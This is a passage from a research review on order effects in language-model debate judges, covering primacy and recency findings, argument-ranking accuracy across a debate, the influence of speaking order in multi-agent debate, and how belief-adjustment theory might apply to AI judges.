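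Igoe and colleagues trained Ibis0 to state accurate probabilities, without rewarding it for ignoring order. When it answered without reasoning, its primacy effect fell from 4.0 points to 1.0. The classifier, trained for the same purpose by a different method, made the most accurate forecasts overall but became more sensitive to order than the original model. An accurate judge may therefore still treat early and late evidence differently.

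### How well models assess early and late arguments

A judge may also understand arguments better in some parts of a debate than in others. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, to rank the arguments in a debate from strongest to weakest. They compared these rankings with a formal score, which starts at 0.5 for every argument, falls when other arguments attack that argument and rises when they support it. A correlation of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

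The test measured how accurately the models ranked the arguments in a debate. With a simple instruction, the correlation was 0.18 for arguments in the first quarter of the debate, 0.31 in the second, −0.04 in the third and 0.19 in the last. When the prompt included worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, it rose to 0.41, 0.72, 0.67 and 0.51. With this prompt, the models were least accurate at the beginning and the end, where a debate's opening case and final rebuttal would appear. Neither pattern is primacy or recency, because the test did not measure which arguments the models favoured.

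The formal score itself depends on speaking order. An argument that nobody attacks keeps its starting score of 0.5, so a false claim in the closing speech can outscore an earlier true claim that was attacked. A judge that matched the score perfectly would still reward the last speaker for claims that the opponent had no chance to answer.

Sanayei and colleagues also shuffled the arguments but kept the same attack and support relations between them. With the better prompt, Llama 3 70B's correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on short debates from an online encyclopedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the jury discussion in the play *Twelve Angry Men*. The model apparently used the natural flow of the conversation to work out what each argument was answering. A test of speaking order should therefore use two orders that both read naturally. Otherwise, the judge may do worse because the conversation no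 longer makes sense.

### When debaters can change their minds

"Debate" also refers to a method in which several models discuss a question until they settle on a joint answer. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) studied groups of one strong model and two copies of a weaker one. The models spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and the majority of their final answers counted as the group's answer. Across ten pairings of models and 798 multiple-choice questions, the strong model had more influence and the group was right more often when the strong model spoke first than when it spoke last.

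This first-speaker effect is weak evidence about how speaking order affects a judge. The first model answers independently, but the second has read that answer and may adopt it. If it does, the third sees two models in agreement and may join them. An early answer can therefore win because it changes what later speakers say and how they vote. In AI safety via debate, the opponent must defend its assigned answer whatever the first speaker says, and neither debater has a vote.

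Group size also complicates the comparison. When the strong model spoke last, it had already seen the answers of two weaker models, which together could outvote it. It may have given way to the majority rather than to the first speaker. Xu and colleagues found that telling the strong model to be less agreeable restored some of its influence, but that instruction would help against either pressure.

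They also describe a 2026 experiment in which a different team collected models' views independently and then changed the order in which other models read them. Views that appeared later had more influence. Early speakers can thus gain by shaping what others say, while readers of a fixed set of views give more weight to the last ones. Judging a transcript is much closer to reading a fixed set of views.

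### Memory and anchors in a language model

Hogarth and Einhorn explained order effects by limited memory and adjustment from an anchor. A language model that judges a finished transcript has the full text available when it gives its verdict, so it does not have to rely on memory of the opening speech. It also has not been asked to state an earlier belief that could serve as an anchor.

The order of the speeches can still affect an AI judge's verdict. Most language models process text in one direction, so their internal representation of each word depends only on that word and the words before it. The opening speech can therefore affect how the model represents the reply, but not the reverse. This asymmetry gives no reason to expect either speaker in particular to benefit, which makes the mixed results across models easier to explain than if every judge had a human-like memory limit.

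Models have other limits that resemble the effects of complexity. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged long debates less accurately, and the models tested by Sanayei and colleagues agreed less with the formal score on debates with 33 or 39 arguments than on one with 11. But a model can lose accuracy without updating step by step. A judge overwhelmed by a long debate might favour the last speaker, the first speaker, the letter A or the longer speech.

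An AI judge's written reasoning is the closest counterpart to an anchor in the belief-adjustment model. If the judge works through the transcript speech by speech and writes that A is ahead so far, it reads that sentence before the next step and can adjust from that assessment as a person would. But models don't always reason this way. In one reasoning trace published by Igoe and colleagues, the model returned several times to the third and sixth findings, which concerned the same drug as the hypothesis, grouping the evidence by relevance rather than order.

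Igoe and colleagues also measured how models' beliefs changed as findings arrived one at a time, which is similar to asking a debate judge for a rating after every turn. Every model overreacted to new findings. Without reasoning, Qwen3's updates were about eight times larger than the outcomes justified, while Ibis0's were close to the right size. In the belief-adjustment model, strong reactions to new evidence produce recency effects. But a judge that overreacts equally to early and late evidence ends up with a belief that is too extreme, without showing an order effect.

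For a language-model judge, the distinction between step-by-step and end-of-sequence judging depends on whether the judge can see its earlier ratings. If an experimenter asks for a rating after every turn but sends each request in a new session containing only the speeches so far, the earlier ratings can't affect the final one. The request after the last speech is then identical to a request for a single verdict on the whole debate, so the belief-adjustment model's predictions for the two ways of judging can't both be right unless they are the same. If all the requests belong to one continuing conversation, the judge can see its earlier ratings and may adjust from them. Igoe and colleagues cite previous research in which language models anchored on numbers they had seen at the start.

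An experimenter could test the psychological part of the theory directly by showing the same simultaneous debates, in both orders, to a judge that gives one verdict and to a copy that rates every speech in a continuing conversation. Both would get the final question in the same wording. If the copy showed more recency than the judge, its earlier ratings would be acting as anchors, as Hogarth and Einhorn described. If it showed more primacy, it would probably be defending its first rating, as Carlson and Russo's jurors defended their early favourites.
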